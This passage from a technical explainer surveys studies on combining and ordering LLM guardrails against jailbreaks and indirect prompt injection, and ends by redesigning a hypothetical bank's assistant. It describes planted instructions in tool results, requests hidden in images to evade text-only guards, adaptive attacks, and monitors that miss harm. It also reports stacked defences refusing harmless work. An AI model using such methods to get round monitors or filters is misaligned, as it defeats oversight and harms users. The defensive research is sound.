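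Parallel edits can also cause errors. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that if input rails change the text, the result can depend on the order in which they finish. It tells developers to run such rails in sequence.

NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an experimental setting that starts the main model before the input checks have finished. If the request then fails a check, the application discards the answer. In NVIDIA's example, this wastes the model's work on the 2% of requests that are unsafe. The setting suits checks that only allow or block, because a check can't edit a prompt the model has already received.

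### Why separate tests don't predict the combined result

Engineers often assume that a second filter will catch most of what the first one misses. Suppose that two filters check the same attacks, and let p1 and p2 be the shares that each one misses. The share that both miss is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

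In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that this formula works only if both filters receive the same text, so it doesn't apply when one defence changes another's input. They tested a stack of seven defences, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Five could block a request. The other two changed how the model answered, one by adding a system prompt that encouraged refusals and the other by taking a vote over altered copies of the request.

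Tested one at a time, the seven defences refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. Stacked together, they refused 83, including the same 60 and another 23 that no defence had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two defences that change how the model answers.

The stack was also less secure than the separate tests suggested. After the researchers removed its strongest member, a guard model, attacks succeeded for 57% of the harmful requests, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the defences in only one order, so the experiment shows the effect of combining them but not of rearranging them. They warn that their estimates don't apply to other orders.

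Combining defences doesn't always cause problems. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences for an AI agent's memory on ordinary conversations without attacks. Running all four together caused no measurable loss of accuracy and used 4.5% more tokens, about the sum of the increases from running each alone. But the defences that check text before the agent stores it blocked only 3 of 750 messages in each run, so they had little opportunity to interfere with the others.

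### DefenseComposer: 66 combinations of defences

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies combinations of defences against indirect prompt injection, drawn from a set of 13. Nine change or filter the text that goes to the model, two restrict or check the agent's tool calls, and two clean the text that tools return.

The researchers chose five stacks of four defences and tested every smaller combination within each stack, keeping the order fixed. Including an undefended agent for comparison, they tested 66 versions of the agent. Each version did 40 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo's simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts, and 240 tasks in which a tool result contained a planted instruction. The planted instructions came in six styles, which differed in how openly they stated the attacker's goal and whose authority they claimed. The main agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

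The table shows four of the versions. "Changes made under attack" is the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded or the agent used any tool that can change something, such as one that sends messages or edits files.

| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Successful attacks | Changes made under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
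| Document delimiters and a limited set of tools | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| Action check and text cleaning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners and an action check | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four-defence stack has the best security scores because its agent hardly does anything. It completed only 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks. No attacks succeeded against the stack at first, but when Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for particular stacks, 8% succeeded against this one, the same share as against the pair in the second row.

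Three of the researchers examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the four-defence stack failed. In 6 cases, one defence caused the same failure by itself. In 30, the combination caused the failure, and the other 2 were unclear. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call. The same stack completed 47.5% of ordinary tasks with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a bank that changed its model would have to test its defences again.

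### How a marker can trigger a cleaning step

Order can matter for two of the defences in that stack. Spotlighting adds an eight-character marker to untrusted text. CommandSans removes text that looks like a command, but skips anything shorter than eight characters. In one task, the agent updates an account containing the names "Emma" and "Johnson". Both names are too short for CommandSans to clean until spotlighting lengthens them.

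| Order | Length of "Emma" when cleaning starts | Length of "Johnson" when cleaning starts | Cleaning calls for the names | Model calls for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, then clean | 12 | 15 | 6 | 28 |
| Clean, then mark | 4 | 7 | 0 | 22 |

The agent handled each name three times, making six unnecessary cleaning calls. It completed the task in both orders, so the wrong order only wasted time and money.

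In another task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. When marking came first, it made the title long enough for CommandSans to clean, and CommandSans removed "Help" because it looked like an instruction. The agent then wrote only "me". When cleaning came first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four attempts.

Reordering doesn't fix every conflict. Spotlighting also added its marker to a file's number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. The solution was to exempt file numbers from marking. In a different stack, two cleaning defences, in either order, deleted details the agent needed for an invitation.

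The experiment provides little evidence on order despite its size, because no two of the 66 versions apply the same pair of defences in opposite orders. Comparing the versions shows what happens when a developer adds or removes a defence. The evidence on order comes from a few individual tasks, which Chen and colleagues ran with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Repairs that keep the original information

Some defences failed because an earlier one had removed information they needed. In one task, the agent had to send a colleague the exact message "Congrats on being the most active user!" A paraphrasing defence changed "Congrats" to "Congratulations", and the agent sent the wrong message. Giving the agent and the action checker the user's original request solved the problem.

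In a related task, the agent had to post a message in the largest Slack channel. It looked up the members of each channel and chose correctly, but the action checker didn't receive those lists and blocked the message because it couldn't verify the choice. When Chen and colleagues supplied the lists, the checker allowed the message. It blocked the message again when they removed only the lists, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the block.

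They then tested three repairs on the full set of tasks, without changing the order of the defences or their rules for allowing and blocking.

| Defences | What the repair kept | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Changes made under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text-editing defences and an action check | The user's original request | 32.5% → 40.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 24.2% → 18.8% |
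| Spotlighting, two text cleaners and an action check | The source of each cleaned passage and its place in the tool result | 5.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 12.5% |
| Document delimiters, a limited set of tools and a text cleaner | The delimiters | 50.0% → 52.5% | 3.3% → 0.0% | 33.3% → 23.3% |

The middle repair raised the number of ordinary tasks completed from 2 to 14 out of 40. The other two gains, of three tasks and one task, could easily be due to chance.

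That repair also raised the share of attacked tasks in which the agent changed something from zero to 12.5% (30 of 240). The attacker didn't achieve the exact goal in any of these 30 tasks. Many of the changes were probably legitimate, since the agent also completed 34.6% of the users' tasks under attack, up from 7.1%. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a message the user requested from one the user didn't want, so some of the changes may have been harmful in ways the attack test didn't detect. A better measure would compare each change with what the user had authorized.

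Even after the repair, the agent with the full stack completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. An agent with just two defences, document delimiters and a limited set of tools, completed 77.5% of the tasks and stopped almost all the same attacks. The bank would do better to start with those two defences than to repair the larger stack.

Chen and colleagues also drew 11 rules from their repairs, such as keeping the user's original request and protecting file numbers from editing. They gave the rules to a coding agent, which used them to repair six pairs of defences that hadn't been used to develop the rules. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 66.7% to 100%, compared with 85.4% when the agent had only the defences' source code. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only eight ordinary tasks for each pair.

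### Who refused the request

A stack's total score doesn't show how much each defence contributed. If the bank's assistant refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, the filter may have blocked all 90, or the model may have refused all 90 after the filter passed them.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by examining the refusals. When their guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the main model never receives the request. Each refusal therefore has only one source, and

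guard's share = guard's blocks ÷ (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

One study tested WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open models that accept text and images, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the guard received | Requests the guard blocked | Requests the model refused | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
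| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, the harmful request was in an attached image, and the text was always the same harmless placeholder. The model received both, but the guard received only the placeholder, so the image was in a blind spot in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with harmless images, and the guard blocked none of those either.

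The total score can hide this. When requests were in images, one of the models and a text-only guard together refused 91 of 100, but the model made all 91 refusals itself and the guard blocked none. With a guard that can also read images, the total was 100, and the guard blocked 99 of them. The difference between the guards was clearer with a model that was less likely to refuse. It gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests without a guard, 59% or 61% with a text-only guard, and 2% with the guard that could read images.

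The 99% in the last row comes from an unrealistic test. The researchers gave the guard the plain request, which a guard in a real application would never receive if the attacker had disguised it. Zhang and colleagues found that this mistake is easy to make. One widely used set of test cases stores the plain request next to the text the attacker sends, without marking which is which. They found no published results inflated by this mistake, but logging what the guard receives would reveal it immediately.

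The guard's share also depends on the order of the defences. The guard ran first, so every request that both it and the model would have refused counted towards the guard's share. To find out what a guard adds, a developer has to compare the pipeline with and without it. In that comparison, WildGuard lowered the success rate of disguised attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it received what the attacker had sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain request.

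### An audit of 5,000 decisions

Even a comparison with and without a defence can mislead if something else also changes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found several such problems in their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE checks text in applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Its first stage applies rules, and its second compares the text with known examples. A policy then determines whether to allow the text, block it or refer it to a person.

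The researchers ran the system on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. The table counts both blocks and referrals as alarms.

| What ran | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine by itself | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Rule engine inside the pipeline | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| Whole pipeline | 94.77% | 11.70% |

The difference between the first and last rows mixes the effect of the later stages with the effect of a new rule engine, because the two rule engines were different programs with the same interface. The later stages may therefore explain only part of the large increase in detected attacks and the rise in false alarms.

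The last two rows come from the same run, so comparing them does show what the later stages did. The later stages cleared 750 of the 801 harmless texts that the rules had flagged, but added 127 new false alarms. They also flagged 468 malicious texts that the rules had missed, but cleared 77 that the rules had caught. They therefore helped mainly by correcting false alarms, which is almost the opposite of what the first comparison suggests.

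The pipeline blocked only 51 texts and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of the total, to a person. If only blocks count as alarms, it caught 0.80% of the malicious texts. Because the test contained no model answers, the filter meant to check them received the first 100 characters of the input instead. That filter caused all 23 blocks of harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

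The pipeline's verdict on a text could also depend on when the text arrived. Of the 51 blocks, 24 came from a rule that blocked texts with high risk scores, and all 24 were among the first 48 texts, when a component that adjusts the score limits was still warming up. The pipeline blocked twelve malicious texts early on, but when identical copies appeared later, it referred them to a person instead. If the researchers had changed the order of the stages and shuffled the texts at the same time, they could have mistaken this effect for the effect of stage order.

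Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find these mistakes because they had kept a record of every decision. The first version of their paper had presented the rule engine's results as those of the whole system.

### What a fair test of order needs

To find out whether two defences should swap places, an engineer has to compare pipelines that differ in nothing else. These studies suggest four requirements:

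- *The same components.* Each defence needs the same version, settings and underlying model in both orders. In an earlier version of his study, Bhowmik reported that one defence had reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. A later check showed that 2.9 of those points came from a change of model.
- *The same requests.* Both pipelines should receive the same harmful and harmless requests in the same sequence, and any component that adjusts itself should start from the same state.
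- *No change except the order.* Moving a defence can break a connection to something else. When Bhowmik wrapped four defences around one another, one of them lost access to the agent's memory. The program crashed, so he noticed the fault, but a silent failure could have looked like a genuine result.
- *A record of what each filter received.* A log of verdicts isn't enough, because it wouldn't show that a filter for answers had received the question, or that a text filter had received only a placeholder.

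The engineer should also run each order several times, because language models don't always give the same result. In Bhowmik's study, two defences that never blocked anything still appeared to change the agent's accuracy on one conversation by 6 and 9 points. Suppose swapping two of the bank's defences changes the verdict on 45 of 1,000 requests. If running the same order twice changes 40 verdicts, there is little evidence that the swap mattered.

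Fixed requests also don't show how an attacker would respond to the new order. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a second round of tests with attacks written for the complete stack in its actual order.

None of these studies meets all the requirements on a large scale. The reversed pairs in *DefenseComposer* come closest, but they cover only a few tasks. The control-room simulator *NRT-Bench* always runs its guardrails in the same order, so its results can't show whether another order would work better.

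Testing every order is rarely practical, since seven defences can run in 5,040 orders. An engineer can test pairs instead, skipping any pair in which both defences only allow or block and neither depends on the other's verdict. The bank could start with masking and the injection check, running the same messages through both orders and saving the text the injection check receives each time. If a verdict changed, the engineer could compare the two saved texts and test whether restoring the masked detail changed the verdict back.

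## Designs that give the filter the information it lacks

No single position in the bank's pipeline gives a filter all the information it needs. The bank can supply the missing information by adding checks, keeping extra copies of the text or recording who wrote each passage, but every option has drawbacks and leaves something the filters can't see.

### Checking again whenever new text arrives

The simplest remedy is to check the message, every retrieved document, every tool result and the answer as each enters the pipeline, so no text reaches the model unchecked.

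The main drawback, apart from delay, is false alarms, which add up over a task. If an agent reads ten tool results per task and the filter's errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless result in 200 will interrupt about 5% of harmless tasks.

Real filters can do much worse. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks on AI agents, tested an injection filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from below 10% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

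Each check on a document still needs the customer's question, and running more checks on the same text will not reveal who wrote it.

### Keeping an original and a masked copy

A local filter, on the bank's own computers, can check Marta's original message while other companies receive only the masked copy.

No published experiment appears to have measured this design, but a related design could enforce it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. The bank could list only itself as a reader of the original, and add the model's provider as a reader of the masked copy. A short program would then block any attempt to send the original to anyone else, even if a developer connected the stages in the wrong order.

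FIDES can also release a limited fact about private data, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, without releasing the data itself. The bank's local filter could attach "requested name matches login: yes" to the masked copy. An outside filter could then distinguish a customer checking her own address from one looking for a former partner's.

The bank has to run and update its own guard model, which may be less accurate than a vendor's. Any name the masking tool misses goes to the outside company. The local filter still can't check documents the application hasn't retrieved yet.

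### Giving the output filter the question as well

A joint check gives the filter both the question and the answer. An output filter that receives only the answer can't reliably classify a reply such as "Yes, that's the right one," because its meaning depends on the question.

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one filter to check the request and another to check the answer alone. Testers found they could get harmful answers that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one that checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

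This is encouraging but weak evidence that the extra context helped. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, so finding only two could be due to chance. The new filter was also a larger model than the old output filter, which may explain part of any improvement.

The joint filter needed 50% more computing power than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller model in front, which checked everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. This version needed 5.4 times less computing power than the single joint filter. A newer, more efficient large model accounts for a factor of three, so the two-stage design and other changes account for a factor of about 1.8.

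Joint checks can also avoid refusing requests that the model would have handled safely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 answers from seven open models. About half of the requests had a malicious label, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. Some of the labels marked prompt injection, not harmful intent, which makes the gap look larger. The researchers also trained five classifiers on requests and answers together. For four of them, adding the answer to the request raised the share of alarms that were correct from 46–49% to 58–64%. Classifiers trained on requests alone might have done better when given only the request.

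The filter may not need to wait for the whole answer. The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score when given only the first 30% of the answer.

A guard that receives the answer may still not use it. In November 2026, Astroware AI released a small guard that checks each token of an answer with the request as context. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports a test of the guard's first version on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, which suggests that it was judging the request rather than the answers.

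This happened because almost 98% of the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without learning to use later tokens. The developers added 106,043 answers, pairing every safe answer with a harmful one to the same request, and averaged the old and new versions of the guard. On six test sets, false alarms fell by 38%, and the average score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100.

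These scores probably overstate the guard's accuracy, because the developers chose the new training examples partly by studying its mistakes on the same six test sets. Even so, it missed 19.5% of harmful answers and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. In an earlier round, averaging lowered the guard's score for catching answers that turned harmful partway through from 72.6% to 47.6%.

On one data-centre chip, the guard could check 64 answers at once, taking about 24 milliseconds for each new token. The guard delays an answer only if the main model writes faster than that. But by the time the guard flags a harmful passage, the user may have read the beginning of it. Lenin and colleagues therefore recommend holding back a short stretch of text when even a small leak is unacceptable. SearchLeak shows the danger, since the browser requested an image before the sanitizer ran.

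The guard doesn't cover tool calls, and it covers retrieved documents only where their text appears in the answer. Checking Marta's question and the assistant's reply together therefore can't show whether a sentence came from the fee schedule or the forum.

### The Jev study: reviewing only the doubtful cases

The bank could save time by reviewing answers only when the request is doubtful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a text has some property, such as being harmful. They used 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sounded dangerous, and compared three arrangements:

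- *No filter.* The main model, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, received every request.
- *Input filter.* Jev blocked any request that it scored at 0.5 or above.
- *Selective review.* Jev blocked requests scored at 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3. For the rest, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
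| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Input filter | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) | 0 |
| Selective review | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 79 |

Selective review answered 23 more harmful requests than the input filter did and refused 17 fewer harmless ones. A bank might accept that tradeoff for questions about fees but not for requests that could lead to violence.

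The review contributed little to this result. With the same score limits and no review, the system would have answered 47 harmful requests and refused 4 harmless ones. The review blocked 13 answers, 7 to harmful requests and 6 to harmless ones. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted the simple input filter so that it also refused 4.0% of harmless requests, it answered 4.6% of the harmful ones, a smaller share than with the original selective review. Adjusting the selective review as well lowered its figure to 3.9%, but this small advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where they chose the settings on 60% of the requests and measured the results on the rest. The settings they chose for selective review didn't use the review, so both arrangements gave the same results.

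Jev received each answer without the question, so this is not evidence against joint checks. In one case, a user asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show. Jev scored the question at 0.41 and the answer at 0.64, and blocked the answer. A reviewer with the question would at least have had the detail about the TV show.

The study also counted any answer to a harmful request other than a refusal as a failure. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, a researcher judged 34 to be harmful.

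### Labels that stay attached to the text

Source tags and delimiters label text inside a prompt, but a model may ignore them. Information-flow control keeps the labels outside the prompt, where ordinary program code enforces them. Untrusted text can still influence an answer, but the code prevents it from determining which actions run.

CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, builds on a pattern that Willison proposed, with two language models that do different jobs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

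1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the documents. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. A separate program runs the plan and fetches the documents.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the documents and returns the values that the plan asks for, such as a summary.
4. The program running the plan records where each value came from, and checks the bank's rules before each tool call.

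Suppose Marta asks why she paid €12, and the forum post contains an instruction to look up another customer's account. The plan contains a search and an answer but no account lookup. The second model may obey the post and write a strange summary, but it can't add a step. If the plan has two branches, the post could still influence which one runs, but both branches were in the plan before anyone retrieved the post.

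FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces x and y into a new piece z, the labels follow two rules:

trust(z) = the lower of trust(x) and trust(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the readers on both lists. At the bank, the fee schedule is trusted and public, the forum post is untrusted and public, and Marta's account record is trusted, but only she and the bank may read it. An answer that uses all three is untrusted, and only Marta and the bank may read it. The application can show it to her but can't send it to the stranger who wrote the post.

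FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner by default, but the planner can request it. Once the planner reads the text, FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted and blocks any important action, such as cancelling a card. This lets FIDES handle some requests that CaMeL can't, such as those where the agent has to read an email to work out what to do next.

When Costa and colleagues gave FIDES suitable rules, it stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo's simulated accounts. With those rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the rules, attacks got through, so the labels alone provided no protection.

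Both designs complete fewer tasks than an agent with no restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that the comparison is unfair because companies usually require a person to approve an unrestricted agent's important actions, and the tests don't count that work. An agent with labels needs approval only for actions that break a rule.

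The agent PRUDENTIA adds a planner that receives the labels and rules in advance. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more tasks without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to declare a document trustworthy. If an email requests ten actions, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. But the user must then check the email in place of the filter, and if they miss a planted instruction, it gets the same authority as the rest of the email.

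Labels can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent fetched a record that contained a planted instruction, and a second put the text into its message to a third. As with the bank's unlabelled template, the message didn't show who had written each part, so the third agent treated all of it as its user's request and followed the instruction. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data.

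They tested it on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without a defence were against two older models. Of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 without a defence fell to 1.5% of attacks and GPT-5.5 to none, so attackers who adapt to the defence would be a better test.

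The effect on task completion was clearer. In a separate test of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for the strongest two. These designs therefore seem to reduce completion less when the models are better at planning.

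### Trust that depends on the channel

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) lets the main model read the text but gives the model no authority to act. Each input arrives through a channel with a fixed rank. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's message, retrieved documents and web pages. A program outside the model chooses the task and permits actions according to these ranks, regardless of what the text contains.

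The model first rewrites each lower-ranked input as information without commands, using the higher-ranked inputs to decide what is relevant. It then answers from the rewritten inputs, which are labeled with their ranks. At the bank, this would remove a command from the forum post but keep the remark about a transfer to Brazil.

Shkolnikov proved that low-ranked text can't authorize an action or change the task the program has chosen. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so he measured that separately. The system resisted 94% of injected instructions, up from 27%, and 87% when attackers adapted to it. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku instead of a summary. The samples were small, and all the results come from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

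Quality on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, and each untrusted channel required one more call to the model. When two sources disagreed, the system followed the higher-ranked one in all 40 cases, compared with 52% for the undefended model. That would help the bank if a forum post contradicted its fee schedule. A label records who made a claim but can't show whether the claim is true. For planted false facts in general, the improvement from 67% to 82% could be due to chance.

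### Reading the model's internal state

A filter can also use the main model's internal activity instead of its text. The model computes this activity from the fully assembled prompt, so no stage can alter the prompt between the check and the model.

Khatri and colleagues trained a probe that reads the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the prompt. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, and runs in under a millisecond. It scored 99%, 83% and 84% on three test sets, using the same kind of combined score as HaloGuard. The 99% covers only plainly worded requests, because the researchers left out the disguised requests in that set. On the third set, the probe did slightly better than WildGuard, which scored 82%. The researchers tested only one model and haven't yet tested the probe against attackers who try to deceive it.

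Anthropic has combined probes with text filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a text filter. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of the original joint filter. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

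*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports less favourable results. At the same false-alarm rate, internal monitors did no better than simple signs in the model's behaviour, such as how likely it was to begin with a refusal. For each of three models, between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests got past both the monitor and Llama Guard 3, and the model answered them.

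A bank that rents its model usually can't read the model's internal activity. Even with access, it couldn't recover details that masking had removed. The activity also doesn't reliably show who wrote a passage, because models themselves confuse the speakers.

### Limits that no order can remove

All these designs give a filter more information, but they don't remove the limit set by its computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards can't reliably catch every harmful request, wherever it runs.

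A system can also limit what an undetected attack can do. Shkolnikov accepts that no defence inside the pipeline can stop every injected instruction, but points out that the damage stays limited if the model has no authority to act. Suppose the bank's filter misses 1% of attacks, and the assistant can read 100,000 customers' records. A filter that misses only 0.1% would reduce the expected number of exposed records by a factor of ten. Restricting the assistant to the logged-in customer's record would reduce that number by a factor of up to 100,000, with no change to the filter.

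This reply works for stolen data and unauthorized payments, but not when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon or false advice about a loan. In those cases, the bank still depends on its filters and the model's training.

### The bank's assistant, rebuilt

The bank should start with permissions. Program code limits the assistant to the logged-in customer's records, and the assistant can't move money. The bank labels each document by author and scans new ones when it adds them. The browser may load images only from a server that can't pass requests on to other addresses.

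The table shows the recommended order for each request. Everything except the main model runs on the bank's own computers.

| Stage | What it receives | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message check | Marta's Portuguese message and her login name | Her exact words and all the names are still present |
| 2. Translation | The same message | The documents and the masking tool are in English, and no placeholder has to survive the translation |
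| 3. Retrieval | The English message | The search can use the real details |
| 4. Document check | Each document separately, with its source label and the question | The text has just arrived, and a short input makes planted instructions easier to find |
| 5. Masking | The message and the documents | The text is about to leave the bank, and one pass covers names in the documents too |
| 6. Templating | The masked text and its source labels | The model can distinguish the bank's sentences from a stranger's |
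| 7. Main model | The assembled prompt | It receives only text that the bank has checked and masked |
| 8. Action check | Any tool call that the model proposes, with its labels | Program code can stop the call before it runs |
| 9. Unmasking | The English answer | The originals return before the last translation and the last check |
| 10. Translation back | The unmasked answer | The translator can't damage a placeholder |
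| 11. Answer check | The Portuguese answer, Marta's original question and her customer record | This is the exact text that she will read, and the browser hasn't displayed it yet |

The action check follows the FIDES rule. Once the model has read a forum post, it can't start an important action by itself. If Marta asks the assistant to cancel a card, the application either plans the cancellation from her message alone or asks her to confirm it.

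The answer check uses a guard model to compare the answer with the question. It also uses fixed rules to block any account number or address that isn't Marta's and to remove links and images that lead outside the bank. For answers about fees, the bank should leave out forum posts, because none of these checks can verify a stranger's claim about a fee.

A bank whose model, search and masking tool all work well in Portuguese could drop both translations and avoid the mistakes they cause. Any bank should compare the old and new orders on the same messages before relying on the new one, since defences can interfere with one another.

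The outside provider still receives Marta's question and any personal details that the masking tool misses. The bank accepts that risk in return for a stronger model than it could run itself. The bank must also protect the original messages and the placeholder table on its own computers.

The message check can run during translation and retrieval because no text leaves the bank until later, so it adds no delay unless it takes longer than those two stages. If the document check and the answer check take 0.4 seconds each, Marta waits an extra 0.8 seconds. With checks as slow as those in Matsuzaki's demonstration, she would wait about 3.5 seconds. She also can't read the answer word by word as the model writes it, because the application must translate and check each sentence before showing it.

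Each question requires two translations and at least three guard calls, one of which is repeated for every document. The bank has to pay for the hardware and for staff to maintain the labels and rules. If the message, document and answer checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless questions, together they could stop up to 3%. The bank should send customers whose questions are stopped to a member of staff instead of refusing to answer.
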